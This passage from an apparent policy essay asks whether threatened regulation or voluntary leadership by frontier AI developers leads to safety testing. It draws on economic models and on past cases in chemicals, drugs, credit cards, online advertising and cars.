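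Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) studied support for laws requiring practices that companies had begun to adopt voluntarily, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that a company's announcement could increase public support for a law, although the effect depended on people's politics.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues studied demand for rules stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler studied support for rules that would make the same practice mandatory for everyone. If that explains the difference, voluntary practice makes it easier for legislators to mandate that practice and harder for them to require more. The law would then make the holdouts catch up with the leaders without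 requiring the leaders to do more.

Critics of safety frameworks think even this is too hopeful. One, replying to Christiano, called frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that they create a perception of safety and distract from efforts to prevent harm. Another pointed to polls suggesting widespread public hostility to advanced AI, and thought there might already be enough political will for a pause in development. METR edited its proposal in October 2023 after readers feared it would seem to offer frameworks as a good substitute for regulation.

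Much of this disagreement is about what governments would have done if companies had never published frameworks, which nobody can observe. Christiano said he had mostly promoted frameworks where the most likely alternative was less action. If he was right, there was little regulation for them to displace. If the critics are right that the public was ready for much stronger regulation, the frameworks may have displaced it.

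### Two models of a firm that moves first

Economists have also modelled industries in which one firm can behave well more easily than its rivals. They disagree about whether that firm's good conduct leads to a stricter law.

The argument holds together in the model in Denicolò (2008), *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*. Two firms make the same product and can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One of them, the leader, is better at using the clean technology. The government would like to require the clean technology if it is cheap enough, but only the firms know what it costs. The government initially expects the cost to be too high, so it leaves both firms alone. The leader can then switch to the clean technology voluntarily, and the government can decide again in a second period.

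The table uses one of Denicolò's numerical examples, scaled so that each firm earns $100 million when both are dirty. Here, "cheap" means the clean technology costs the leader nothing extra.

| Profit per period | If the clean technology is cheap | If it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Either firm, when both are dirty | $100 million | $100 million |
| The leader, when only it is clean | $100 million | $56 million |
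| The leader, when the law requires both to be clean | $156 million | $127 million |
| Its rival, when the law requires both to be clean | $25 million | $14 million |

The leader wants the law whether or not the technology is cheap, because the law hurts its rival much more. It would therefore tell the government that the technology was cheap even if this was false. The government can learn nothing from such a statement, which economists call cheap talk.

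Actually switching is more convincing. The leader loses nothing by going first if the technology is cheap, but if it is expensive, the leader gives up $44 million in the first period to gain $27 million in the second. It would do so only if the second period mattered more than about 1.65 times as much as the first, perhaps because it lasted longer. Below that threshold, only a leader with low costs goes first, so a government that sees the leader switch can safely regulate.

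Above that level, a leader with high costs may bluff, and the government will sometimes impose a law whose costs exceed its benefits. The model then has a second possible outcome, in which the leader stays dirty and the government never regulates.

Denicolò calls the conditions for this restrictive. The leader must gain from the law even though its own costs rise, the law must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, the government must be too pessimistic to regulate without a signal, and the leader must care enough about later profits. In the model, the leader goes back to the dirty technology in the second period if no law follows, much like the quiet abandonment that Anthropic described.

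Denicolò's main example, taken from an earlier case study, is the oil company Arco. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base new standards on it. The regulator adopted stricter rules despite the industry association's opposition. The industry then became more concentrated, so Arco may well have profited from its rivals' higher costs.

AI developers would fit this model if a safety law would move a lot of business from holdouts to leaders, but it's not clear that one would. Anthropic noted in 2024 that a frontier AI model needs chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule costing $30 million might not shift many customers. The theoretical model also assumes that the harm is known and the cost of preventing it is uncertain. With AI, legislators are unsure about both, and they may learn more about the harm from a leader's tests.

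*Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) reached the opposite result. In its model, two firms compete on quality, which could mean how environmentally friendly a product is, and the government plans to set a minimum standard. If the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets the standard, the government sets a weaker one and society is worse off.

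The earlier working paper, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), explains why firms would want a weak standard. A minimum standard pushes both firms to improve, but it also makes their products more alike, so they compete harder on price and their profits fall. Committing early probably works because the leader has already fixed its quality and won't improve it in response to the standard. A strict standard then does less good, and the government has less reason to choose one. Lutz and colleagues warned in particular about long delays between when a legislature decides to regulate and when the detailed rules are issued, because a delay gives the leader time to commit.

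The leader's attitude to the law depends on why it is ahead. Arco could meet a strict standard more cheaply than its rivals, so the standard helped it. But a strict standard can hurt a firm whose customers pay extra for its better product, because it makes rivals' products better too. An AI developer that attracts business customers with its reputation for safety might lose some of that advantage if every rival had to run the same tests. If customers can't see the testing and won't pay for it, the developer has more to gain from a law. One company could be in both positions with different customers, and might then support a law but try to keep it mild.

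A leader also does not always know which effect its conduct will have. The Erb Institute's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”* summarises work by Lyon and Maxwell on companies with low compliance costs. If such a company does a lot voluntarily, it makes regulation less likely but also reveals that its costs are low. If a law passes anyway, regulators may enforce it more strictly against that company.

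Urpelainen is less worried about companies' motives in *Frontrunners and Laggards*. Firms in his model also act early to bring on a law, and they do it to keep new competitors out. But the regulator learns the cost of compliance more accurately and gets a credible commitment that production will continue. Urpelainen concluded that the public doesn't always lose when a company seeks regulation for profit.

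### DuPont and the ozone layer

Supporters of the argument can point to DuPont, which helped bring about a ban on one of its own products. DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used for decades to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on earth from ultraviolet radiation.

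DuPont responded with a promise that looks a lot like a safety framework. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) reports that the company pledged, in advertisements and to Congress, to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed that they endangered health. DuPont would judge the evidence itself. Meanwhile it opposed regulation, and in 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to resist new limits.

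The politics changed in 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The American environmental group NRDC had already sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act, and NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says a settlement committed the agency to decide about domestic CFC production by 1986. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) found that one of DuPont's environmental managers and the director of the alliance both believed strict American regulation was coming unless industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 2000.

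DuPont had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. A purely American law would have bound DuPont and left its European rivals free. American manufacturers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market when the United States banned CFCs in aerosols and European producers carried on. Substitutes were also likely to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were still available. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in chemicals "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

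The case is good evidence for step 3, since DuPont dropped its opposition when it expected a law to help it. It also shows how much step 4 matters, because American legislators had no power over the European holdouts and a treaty was needed. The European companies eventually accepted limits, though reluctantly and partly because they too could profit from substitutes.

But DuPont hadn't shown that anyone could do without CFCs, which is what the holdout argument needs a leader to do. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several replacements, but all proved too toxic or too expensive, and in the early 1980s the company stopped funding the work. Smith found that it began spending seriously on substitutes only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. Denicolò also uses DuPont as an example and attributes its advantage to early investment in better technology, which fits these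 dates badly. A threatened law and an expected profit explain DuPont's change of position better than a wish to show regulators what was possible.

Accounts differ on whether DuPont broke with the rest of its industry. Denicolò says it left the alliance to lobby for tighter rules, while Maxwell and Briscoe say it persuaded the alliance from within and waited for the alliance to announce the new policy first. According to Smith, the other members felt betrayed.

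Johnson Wax, a less famous company in the same story, fits the argument better. In 1975 the company, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed ending the inessential uses of CFCs in aerosols, and the EPA banned them in 1978. By then it was clear that companies could sell furniture polish without CFCs. But a federal ban might well have come without Johnson Wax, because consumers had been turning against aerosols, Oregon had passed its own ban, and Congress had held hearings.

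DuPont's original promise had little effect. In February 1988, when American senators urged the company to stop making CFCs, it replied that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. It later announced a phase-out, but it was still making CFCs in 1995 and said that the US government had asked it to. The company said it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986 and had made less than the treaty allowed for several years.

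### Why the two arguments conflict

The threat of regulation works only if companies believe that good conduct will spare them a law. Supporters of the holdout argument want to use the same good conduct to pass one, so the threat stops working on companies that expect this.

The threat of a law works because testing makes the law less likely, so that p1 is smaller than p0 in the inequality V < (p0 − p1) × R. The problem with the holdout argument is that, in it, testing makes the law more likely.

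If a law would cost a developer $200 million, and testing raises the chance that it passes from 0.4 to 0.6, the right-hand side is −0.2 × $200 million, or −$40 million. The developer would refuse to test even if testing were free. It would do better to keep quiet, and perhaps to let legislators think that testing was impossibly difficult.

R is negative if the developer would profit from the law. If the law would be worth $50 million to it, R is −$50 million and the right-hand side becomes plus $10 million, which still doesn't cover the $30 million cost of testing. The law would have to be worth $150 million to the developer before it would test just to bring the law about.

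So leaders usually need some other motive. Their staff may care about safety, their customers may ask for it, or the leaders themselves may fear a scandal after a disaster or believe what they say about the risks. Any of these could lead to voluntary testing that legislators can then build on, but none comes from a threat to regulate. The holdout argument works only if leaders would have acted anyway, or at least don't much mind a law.

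A company can respond to both pressures without contradicting itself if they concern different laws. DuPont supported a treaty when it expected a strict American law. An AI developer might likewise support a mild law because it makes a harsh one less likely. Suppose a disclosure law would cost a developer $5 million, and supporting it cuts the chance of a licensing law that would cost $200 million from 40% to 20%. The developer's expected licensing costs fall by $40 million, and it can honestly say that it favours regulation.

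Anthropic drew a similar contrast when it endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of a California bill that the governor had vetoed the year before. That doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, since it had called the earlier bill positive overall and had asked for disclosure laws well before SB 53. But when a leading company supports a law, legislators should still ask which other law it might be replacing.

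Legislating after companies have behaved well also does longer-term harm, because it breaks, or seems to break, the promise implied in the legislature's threat. This matters all the more because new models bring new dangers, and legislators will want voluntary action on those dangers before knowing enough to write rules. Companies that expect a law after every voluntary step may decide not to take the next one.

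### A law that applies only to holdouts

Legislators could avoid most of this conflict by threatening only the firms that don't comply. Suppose there are again six developers, and testing costs each of them $30 million. The threatened law has a 0.4 chance of passing and would cost each developer it covers $200 million, but it would exempt any developer that tests. Testing therefore costs a developer $30 million, while not testing has an expected cost of 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million.

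With an exemption for developers that test, each developer does better by testing, whatever the other five do. It can no longer free ride on its rivals' testing, as it could under a threat to regulate the whole industry.

The leaders also have less reason to worry about encouraging legislation. If their testing raises the chance of the law from 0.4 to 0.6, a holdout's expected cost rises from $80 million to $120 million, while the leaders still pay $30 million each. The two arguments then support each other, because each company that complies increases the pressure on those that don't.

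A law with an exemption can also make lawmakers' promise not to regulate companies that behave well more believable. Companies have to trust legislators to remember who behaved well until the law passes, when the exemption is written into statute. A leader that stops testing loses the exemption, so the law also helps hold leaders to their word. Lawmakers can get a similar effect with a safe harbour, where the law covers every firm but treats those following an approved code as complying. The EU's code of practice works partly this way, whereas California's SB 53 places the same duties on leaders and holdouts.

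A company's exemption has to depend on whether it keeps its commitments, because some holdouts sign commitments and then ignore them. If signing were enough, every developer would sign and the law would apply to nobody. Somebody therefore has to check each company's testing.

The law must also be tougher on holdouts than the commitment is on the companies that keep it. Suppose the law only requires the $30 million of testing that the leaders already do. Testing now would cost a holdout $30 million. If it waits, it has a 0.4 chance of having to pay that later, so its expected cost is $12 million. Even if the law were 90% likely to pass, the expected cost of waiting would be only $27 million. The law would make holdouts test once it took effect, but the prospect of it would give them no reason to start earlier.

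## What do studies of other industries show about threatened regulation?

In the early 1990s, American politicians openly considered controlling the prices of drug companies and credit card issuers, and both industries changed their prices. Economists have studied these cases, and other researchers have studied threatened regulation of toxic chemicals, climate disclosure and air pollution. The results suggest that a threat can change conduct that outsiders can easily see, but there is much less evidence that it changes anything else.

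### Telling a threat apart from everything else

Nobody can observe the same industry both with and without a threat, so researchers have to rule out other reasons for what companies did, such as a trend that had already begun. For example, if emissions fall after politicians threaten a law on toxic chemicals, the cause may be equipment that the plants ordered years before.

Another problem is selection, which means the companies that volunteer differ from those that don't. Suppose half of an industry's plants join a voluntary programme and cut their emissions by 30% over five years, while the others cut theirs by 10%. The programme appears to have cut its members' emissions by an extra 20 percentage points. But if those plants were already planning to modernise, they might have made the same cuts without it. Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is, such as when the dirtiest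 companies join to repair their reputations.

Researchers often try to get around these problems by comparing companies that should respond differently to the same threat. The companies with the most reason to act are those the law would cost the most and those whose conduct most affects whether it passes. If they respond most, the threat is a likelier explanation than a trend that affects every company. The evidence is stronger if the same companies behaved differently a year earlier, when the threat was weaker. Companies with more at stake may still differ from the rest in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment.

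### Drug prices during the health care debate

Drug prices became a political issue in the United States around 1990. Merck promised that year not to raise its prices faster than inflation, but no other major drug company joined it. In January 1993, President Bill Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a health care task force, and leaks that spring suggested that its plan would include price controls. By one measure, drug companies' shares lost over 40% of their value relative to the market during the year the administration was preparing the plan.

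Other companies then copied Merck. Nine companies, including Merck, had made the pledge by March 1993, and twelve more made it during the year (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006, *Coordinating on Lower Prices*). The industry's trade association seems to have doubted that companies would keep separate promises. It asked the Department of Justice for an exemption from antitrust law so it could enforce a common limit. When the department asked why companies that had already pledged needed a formal agreement, the association cited independent audits and a policy for dealing with companies that deviated. The department refused the request on 1 October 1993.

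Ellison and Wolfram found that many companies had coordinated anyway. They examined the list prices of 106 best-selling drugs, counting each strength and package size as a separate product. Between April and October 1993, companies changed the prices of 162 products, and 82 of those changes were increases that rounded to 4.2%. No earlier six-month period had more than two such increases. In the same months of 1992, only 60 products had increases between 3.15% and 5.25%.

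The figure of 4.2% is odd, because annual consumer price inflation hadn't been above 4% since July 1991. The only relevant match that Ellison and Wolfram could find was the rise in drug producers' own prices in 1992, which the association's president had quoted in a speech. The industry may therefore have measured its restraint against its own earlier price rises. (A company could raise one product's price by 4.2% and still keep its average increase below inflation, so the figure doesn't prove that anybody broke the pledge.)

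To test whether politics was the reason, Ellison and Wolfram looked at which companies coordinated. They expected companies that sold more to elderly people to feel most threatened, because the government could control those prices through Medicare, its health insurance scheme for the elderly. These companies were more likely than others to choose a 4.2% increase in 1993, but had been less likely to keep their increases close to that level in 1992. This change fits the idea that the threat had affected their behaviour.

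But the evidence for this link is thin. If there were no link, chance alone would produce one as strong as the 1993 result nearly one time in ten. The researchers also expected companies with many years left on their patents to show more restraint, because they had more future profit to protect, but found no clear sign that these companies coordinated more. Ellison and Wolfram's earlier version, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer patents slowed their price rises more than competitors in 1992 and 1994, but it couldn't distinguish well between companies' pricing in 1993. The overall pattern of increases in 1993 is much better evidence of a response to politics than the differences between companies are.

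Companies with long patents did, however, increase their political donations much more than other companies did. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies may have used pledges and donations as substitutes, as we would expect if companies choose the cheaper way to avoid a law.

It's also unclear how much customers gained. List prices are public, but wholesale buyers negotiate discounts from them. Ellison and Wolfram had data on what buyers paid for antibiotics, and found only some evidence of coordination in those prices. Companies may have tried to limit real prices and found it hard to do with so many products and buyers, or they may mainly have wanted to look restrained, which Ellison and Wolfram call "window dressing".

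Ellison and Wolfram describe an earlier study of oil companies that fits the same explanation. Stephen Erfle and Henry McMillan found that, during the oil shock of the late 1970s, large American producers held down the price of household heating oil relative to the oil they sold to electricity companies. The producers were more likely to do this when the evening television news covered the shock heavily. Voters buy heating oil and would notice its price, but few know what electricity companies pay for oil.

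The administration's plan, released in September 1993, contained no price controls for drugs, and Congress shelved the legislation a year later. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the companies most affected then raised their prices faster to catch up, so the restraint apparently lasted, at least for the few years the data cover. Their study doesn't show whether the restraint was good for the public, since lower prices can also reduce research into new drugs.

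### Credit card rates after a Senate vote

The threat to credit card companies was more sudden. There had been little discussion of capping their interest rates before 11 November 1991, when President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like to see credit card rates come down. Within two days the Senate had voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%. The largest issuers were then charging 19.8%. The banks lobbied hard, the White House retracted Bush's comments, and by 19 November the House of Representatives was unlikely to pass the bill. But members of Congress kept proposing to study the market and reconsider a cap after 12 or 18 months. The threat had mostly faded by late April 1992.

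Average credit card rates had barely moved for years before the threat of regulation. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, estimates that rates were about 0.6 percentage points lower within a year than past rates would have predicted, and about 2.1 points lower within three years.

He also compared the 20 largest issuers with the others in a group of nearly 200. Members of Congress had talked almost exclusively about the largest, so only those issuers' rates were likely to affect whether a law passed. In 1992 the largest issuers cut their rates by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more than smaller issuers did, or by 1.0 to 1.3 points more after an adjustment for customer defaults. One of these four estimates was too uncertain to rule out chance.

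Stango warns against attributing the whole fall in rates to the threat. AT&T and other large companies from outside banking had recently started to issue cards, and they competed hard on price, mostly against the largest banks. Better credit scoring also let issuers offer lower rates to some customers. Either change could have lowered rates, and lowered them most at the banks that politicians were criticising.

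He therefore turned to share prices, which react within days. In the first eleven trading days after Bush's remark, the large issuers' shares fell by 10.6%, while the market fell by 3.9%. Most of these companies held only about a tenth of their assets in credit cards, so investors must have expected a cap to be very costly for that part of the business.

If cutting rates made a cap less likely, investors should have bid up the shares of both the issuer that cut and its rivals, because one bank's cut would have reduced the risk for all of them. Stango compared cuts that issuers announced during the threat with cuts announced at other times between 1986 and 1996.

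| Average change in share price over the five days after a rate cut, allowing for movements in the whole market | During the threat | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| The bank that cut its rates | up about 11% | almost no change |
| Its rivals | up 4–5% | down less than 1% |

The rivals' gains are hard to explain without the threat, since a competitor's price cut would normally be bad news. They also show how free riding could arise, because a bank that did nothing still gained 4% to 5% when another bank cut its rates. But the bank that cut its rates gained more than twice as much, whereas each of the six AI developers in the earlier example lost money by testing. One reason for the difference may be that a lower rate attracts customers, while finishing a safety test usually doesn't.

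These results rest on only three announcements. Two other cuts came in the first two days after Bush spoke, and Stango couldn't separate their effects from that of the threat. The results also depend on the date chosen for the end of the threat. Banc One cut its rates on 28 April 1992, the day after the newspaper article that Stango used as the end date. When he included that cut in the threat period, the gains for the period became smaller and less certain.

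Share prices measure what investors expect, which may differ from what companies later do. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, unexpectedly allowed more climate proposals to go to a shareholder vote. Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy*, found that companies with high carbon emissions lost 1.6% of their value when the regulator announced the change. They found no evidence that these companies then reduced their emissions or even promised to. The pressure came from shareholders rather than a threatened law, but the result is still a reason not to treat a falling share price as proof that companies changed their conduct. Stango's study provides stronger evidence because he could also observe the rates.

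### Toxic chemicals and climate disclosure

Pollution is a closer comparison with AI safety than prices are, because the harm falls on people who aren't the companies' customers. Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction of their theoretical work, that companies pollute less when regulation is more likely. They examined releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that no regulation limited at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the industries responsible were generally not shrinking.

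Bad publicity alone might have caused that fall, without any threat of regulation, because the federal government began to require public disclosure of toxic releases in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues therefore compared US states, using conservation group members per head as a sign of how likely each state was to regulate. They reasoned that organised residents find it easier to lobby for a law.

One problem with this measure is that people may join a conservation group because a nearby plant pollutes. Membership would then be high in heavily polluted states, which could hide any effect of the threat. To deal with this, the researchers used two-stage least squares, which first predicts each state's membership from other characteristics and then tests whether states with higher *predicted* membership have lower releases. They found that these states did have lower releases. The method removes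 the problem only if the characteristics used for the prediction have no separate effect on pollution.

Even so, besides lobbying legislators, conservation group members complain to newspapers, protest at factory gates, sue companies and work for them. Any of these activities might make a state with many members cleaner. The study is good evidence that local pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence that companies cut pollution because they fear a law.

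Over the same period, the states' releases per dollar of goods manufactured became more similar. Only Montana did not improve. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that disclosure had made regulation a real possibility in most states where residents had previously been too hard to organise, but not yet in Montana. If so, the disclosure law strengthened the threat of further laws, because residents could now see what they might want a legislature to stop.

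Researchers have also studied whether a threat leads companies to disclose information at all. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) looked at companies that the Carbon Disclosure Project, an investor-backed group, had asked about their emissions and climate strategies. Shareholders had also put pressure on some of these companies. SSIR, a magazine about social innovation, names Dow Chemical and Exxon Mobil among the companies that received environmental resolutions from shareholders between 2004 and 2006 and shared data with the project in 2006 and 2007.

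Reid and Toffel found that companies were more likely to answer questions about their emissions if US states were threatening to regulate their industry. Threats against other industries had a similar effect, apparently because managers took them as a warning. However, a company can answer fully without cutting its emissions. States may also have threatened industries in which companies were already preparing to disclose.

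Work on the oil industry gives some reason to think that political pressure can change a company's internal practices. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* covers American petroleum companies from 1982 to 2010. Companies tended to adopt new internal practices when climate activists testified at congressional hearings, and to change how they presented themselves to the public when activists protested against them directly. Companies that faced more protests were also less likely to respond to pressure from Congress. This is the most direct evidence here that a possible law changes more than appearances, though a company can adopt a new practice without reducing its emissions.

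### Who keeps a promise to police itself?

The best evidence on whether companies follow through on a promise comes from American air pollution law. The EPA offered to waive or reduce penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. A company could commit to policing itself under this policy, but it might or might not follow through.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study when compliance improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

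The second result has two possible explanations. Short and Toffel think that a threat can undermine a company's own wish to behave well, which would be a reason not to use threats to make companies keep their promises. But companies that volunteer without a threat may have been more willing to comply from the start. In that case, the threat may have done no harm and only brought in less willing companies, which is the selection problem again.

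The threats in this study were also threats to punish companies under an existing law, and a threat to pass a new law may work differently. Álvarez Ugarte separates the two kinds of threat, but cites Short and Toffel as evidence that a legal environment committed to enforcement pushes companies into voluntary agreements. That is compatible with Short and Toffel's findings about surveillance, but leaves out their findings about explicit threats.

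His survey says that researchers have "consistently found the effectiveness of threats", and mentions work on hedge funds, Swedish textile companies and British utilities, among others. But this literature probably makes threats look more effective than they are. Researchers are drawn to episodes in which a politician made a conspicuous threat and an industry then acted, because there is less to write about when companies ignore a threat.

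Short and Toffel's result about monitoring is easier to apply. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" make companies keep these promises. Short adds that activists can do some of this monitoring. But Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Legislators worried about holdouts should take this seriously, because the companies whose promises matter most may be the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

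The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with hardly any enforcement. Its trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, when the industry's reputation was suffering after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Every member had to commit to codes of conduct on pollution and safety, but for years the association didn't require outside checks and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

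In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. They attributed this to opportunism, since a company could join, share in the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

Selection might still explain the difference, because large companies with much to clean up had more reason to join. To address this, a 2013 study of the same programme by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger predicted which companies would join from the characteristics of the other plants each company owned. They used the prediction to separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity,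 by about 16%. The exact figure depends on whether the prediction removes selection, but the error would have to be large for Responsible Care to have reduced pollution.

Why membership would increase pollution isn't clear, but a company that can point to a respected programme may feel less pressure from neighbours and regulators. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide had already used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. An AI developer could use a signed safety commitment in the same way.

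In 2009, Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes. They found mixed results, with generally modest improvements, and stressed how hard it is to separate a programme's effect from existing differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They also noted that programmes can influence companies that never join. If a non-member copies a member's cleaner process, comparing the two will understate the programme's effect.

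Binding rules can do better without being very prescriptive. In the 1990s, 14 US states required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares plants subject to these rules with others, in a sample of just over 31,000, and reports a measurable improvement in environmental performance.

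These state laws resemble a requirement to write a safety framework, since each company must have a plan but writes its own. Responsible Care also left much of the detail to each company, and its members did worse than non-members. The legal duty may explain the difference, although the 14 states might also have had greener politics or more cooperative plants. A better test, which nobody has done, would compare the same plan in the same industry with and without a law requiring it.

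### How much of this applies to AI?

The effect of threatened regulation is harder to measure in AI. Stango compared nearly 200 card issuers, and the study of state planning laws covered thousands of plants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell why one responded to a threat and another didn't. Comparing US states won't help much either, because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them. Any estimate of a threat's effect on AI safety will probably rely on timing and on what the companies say about their motives.

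Banks and AI developers also give up different things when they respond to a threat of regulation. A bank that cuts its credit card rate earns less from each customer but may attract new ones, and it can raise the rate again if the threat passes. A developer that delays a release for a month of testing may lose customers to a rival and can't get the month back. If the two companies faced equally serious threats, the developer would have less reason to act.

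The biggest difference is what legislators can observe. In 1991 senators had a rate of 14% in mind and could look up any bank's rate. Plants report their toxic releases in standard categories, so a campaigner can compare one year with the next, though the companies supply the numbers and may get them wrong.

Some safety work by AI developers is also easy to check. Legislators can see whether a company has published a safety framework and whether a report on a model came out before the model did. They could also see how many days outside testers had with the model if companies agreed to disclose it. A threat of regulation tied to facts like these might well work, as the threat of a rate cap seems to have.

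The threat of regulation would be less likely to improve the quality of the tests. Drug companies had public list prices and private discounts, and the evidence that they held prices down was clearest for the list prices. AI developers might respond to a threat in a similar way, by publishing longer frameworks and more test results while putting no more effort into finding out whether a model is dangerous. Counting pages or days of testing wouldn't show whether that effort had increased.

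Safety test results are also harder to interpret than emissions figures. If a plant truthfully reports that it released fewer tonnes of a toxic chemical, it has polluted less. But if a developer truthfully reports that its new model failed a test of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, the model may still have that ability. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or none of the software a real attacker would use. A careless test can therefore make a dangerous model look safe, and it costs less than a careful one. To know whether a result was reliable, legislators would need outside experts with access to the model and enough time to repeat the test.

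## What happened in other industries when threats faded or some firms refused?

The threat to cap credit card rates faded in under six months, so we can't learn much from it about how long a promise lasts after legislators lose interest. AI companies would have to keep their safety promises for years, through elections and long periods of little public attention. Advertising networks, carmakers, chemical companies and social media platforms have all made promises under threat of legislation, and enough time has passed to see what happened to those promises.

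### Online advertising

In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, published a survey of about 1,400 websites. In the survey's main random sample, 92% of sites collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it, according to later FTC testimony. In July the FTC (1998) told Congress that an effective system of self-regulation "has yet to emerge" and presented a model for legislation. Congress passed a law protecting children's data that October.

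In 1999 the FTC was willing to wait before asking for a law to protect everyone else. Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that the industry had made real progress and that "because of that progress" he didn't think legislation was necessary yet, Chalmers reported. This is a clear case of forestalling. One commissioner, Sheila Anthony, thought the time might already be right for minimum standards.

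That November, several advertising networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). These networks place adverts on many websites and can track people from one site to the next. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, describes the NAI as the industry's response to calls for a privacy law.

In May 2000 the FTC changed its mind. Its new survey found that 88% of sites now disclosed something about their practices, but only a fifth even partly followed all four of the FTC's basic privacy principles. Pitofsky said the industry's efforts "have not been enough", and the agency asked Congress to legislate, according to Out-Law News' *FTC recommends laws to protect consumer privacy on-line*. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, calling this "an unwarranted reversal", according to an FTC press release. Two months later the FTC approved the NAI's principles, under which members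 would tell people about tracking and let them opt out.

The threat faded in October 2001, when Pitofsky's successor, Timothy Muris, said the agency would enforce existing laws and not seek new ones. The NAI had listed twelve members in November 2000. World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* found five a year later, and only two in 2002 and 2003. Companies left and rejoined "without any apparent consequence". The NAI published no list of former members, so the report reconstructed one from archived web pages.

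These numbers overstate how many companies chose to leave, because the dot-com crash hit the industry at the same time. The World Privacy Forum list for 2000 includes NetGravity, which belonged to DoubleClick, another member. Five more members belonged to one holding company, CMGI, and disappeared when its advertising business collapsed, without anyone deciding to break a promise.

Better evidence comes from the companies that entered the business later and never joined the NAI. In 2007 the NAI had five members, while Alan Chapell, an advertising expert, told an industry forum that year that the field had 50 or more companies. Even the members' promise worked poorly. People opted out by accepting a cookie, a small file stored by their browser, and *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007) found that this cookie did not work consistently.

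The FTC returned to targeted advertising in November 2007 with a public meeting, and its staff proposed new principles for self-regulation the following month. The NAI rewrote its code and grew to dozens of members over the next few years. Some of that growth would have happened anyway because the industry was growing, but the timing fits the idea that companies join when regulators are watching. The organisation still exists, and the Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* marks its 25th year. Congress never passed the general privacy law that the FTC had requested in 2000, so networks that had stayed out of the NAI faced no penalty for it.

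### European cars

The European carmakers made a much more precise promise. In 1998 their association, ACEA, agreed with the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from 186 in 1995. DieselNet's *EU* also lists an interim range of 165–170 g/km for 2003 and a possible extension to 120 g/km by 2012. The Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises for 2009, so there was no important holdout. The Commission had said it would propose a law if the industry failed.

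Everyone could follow the industry's progress, because a standard laboratory test produced a figure for every model and the Commission published regular reports. The weakness was that the target applied to ACEA's members collectively. If an association has ten members of equal size, and nine reach 140 g/km while the tenth stays at 170, the average is 143. The association has broken its promise, but the tenth company never made one of its own.

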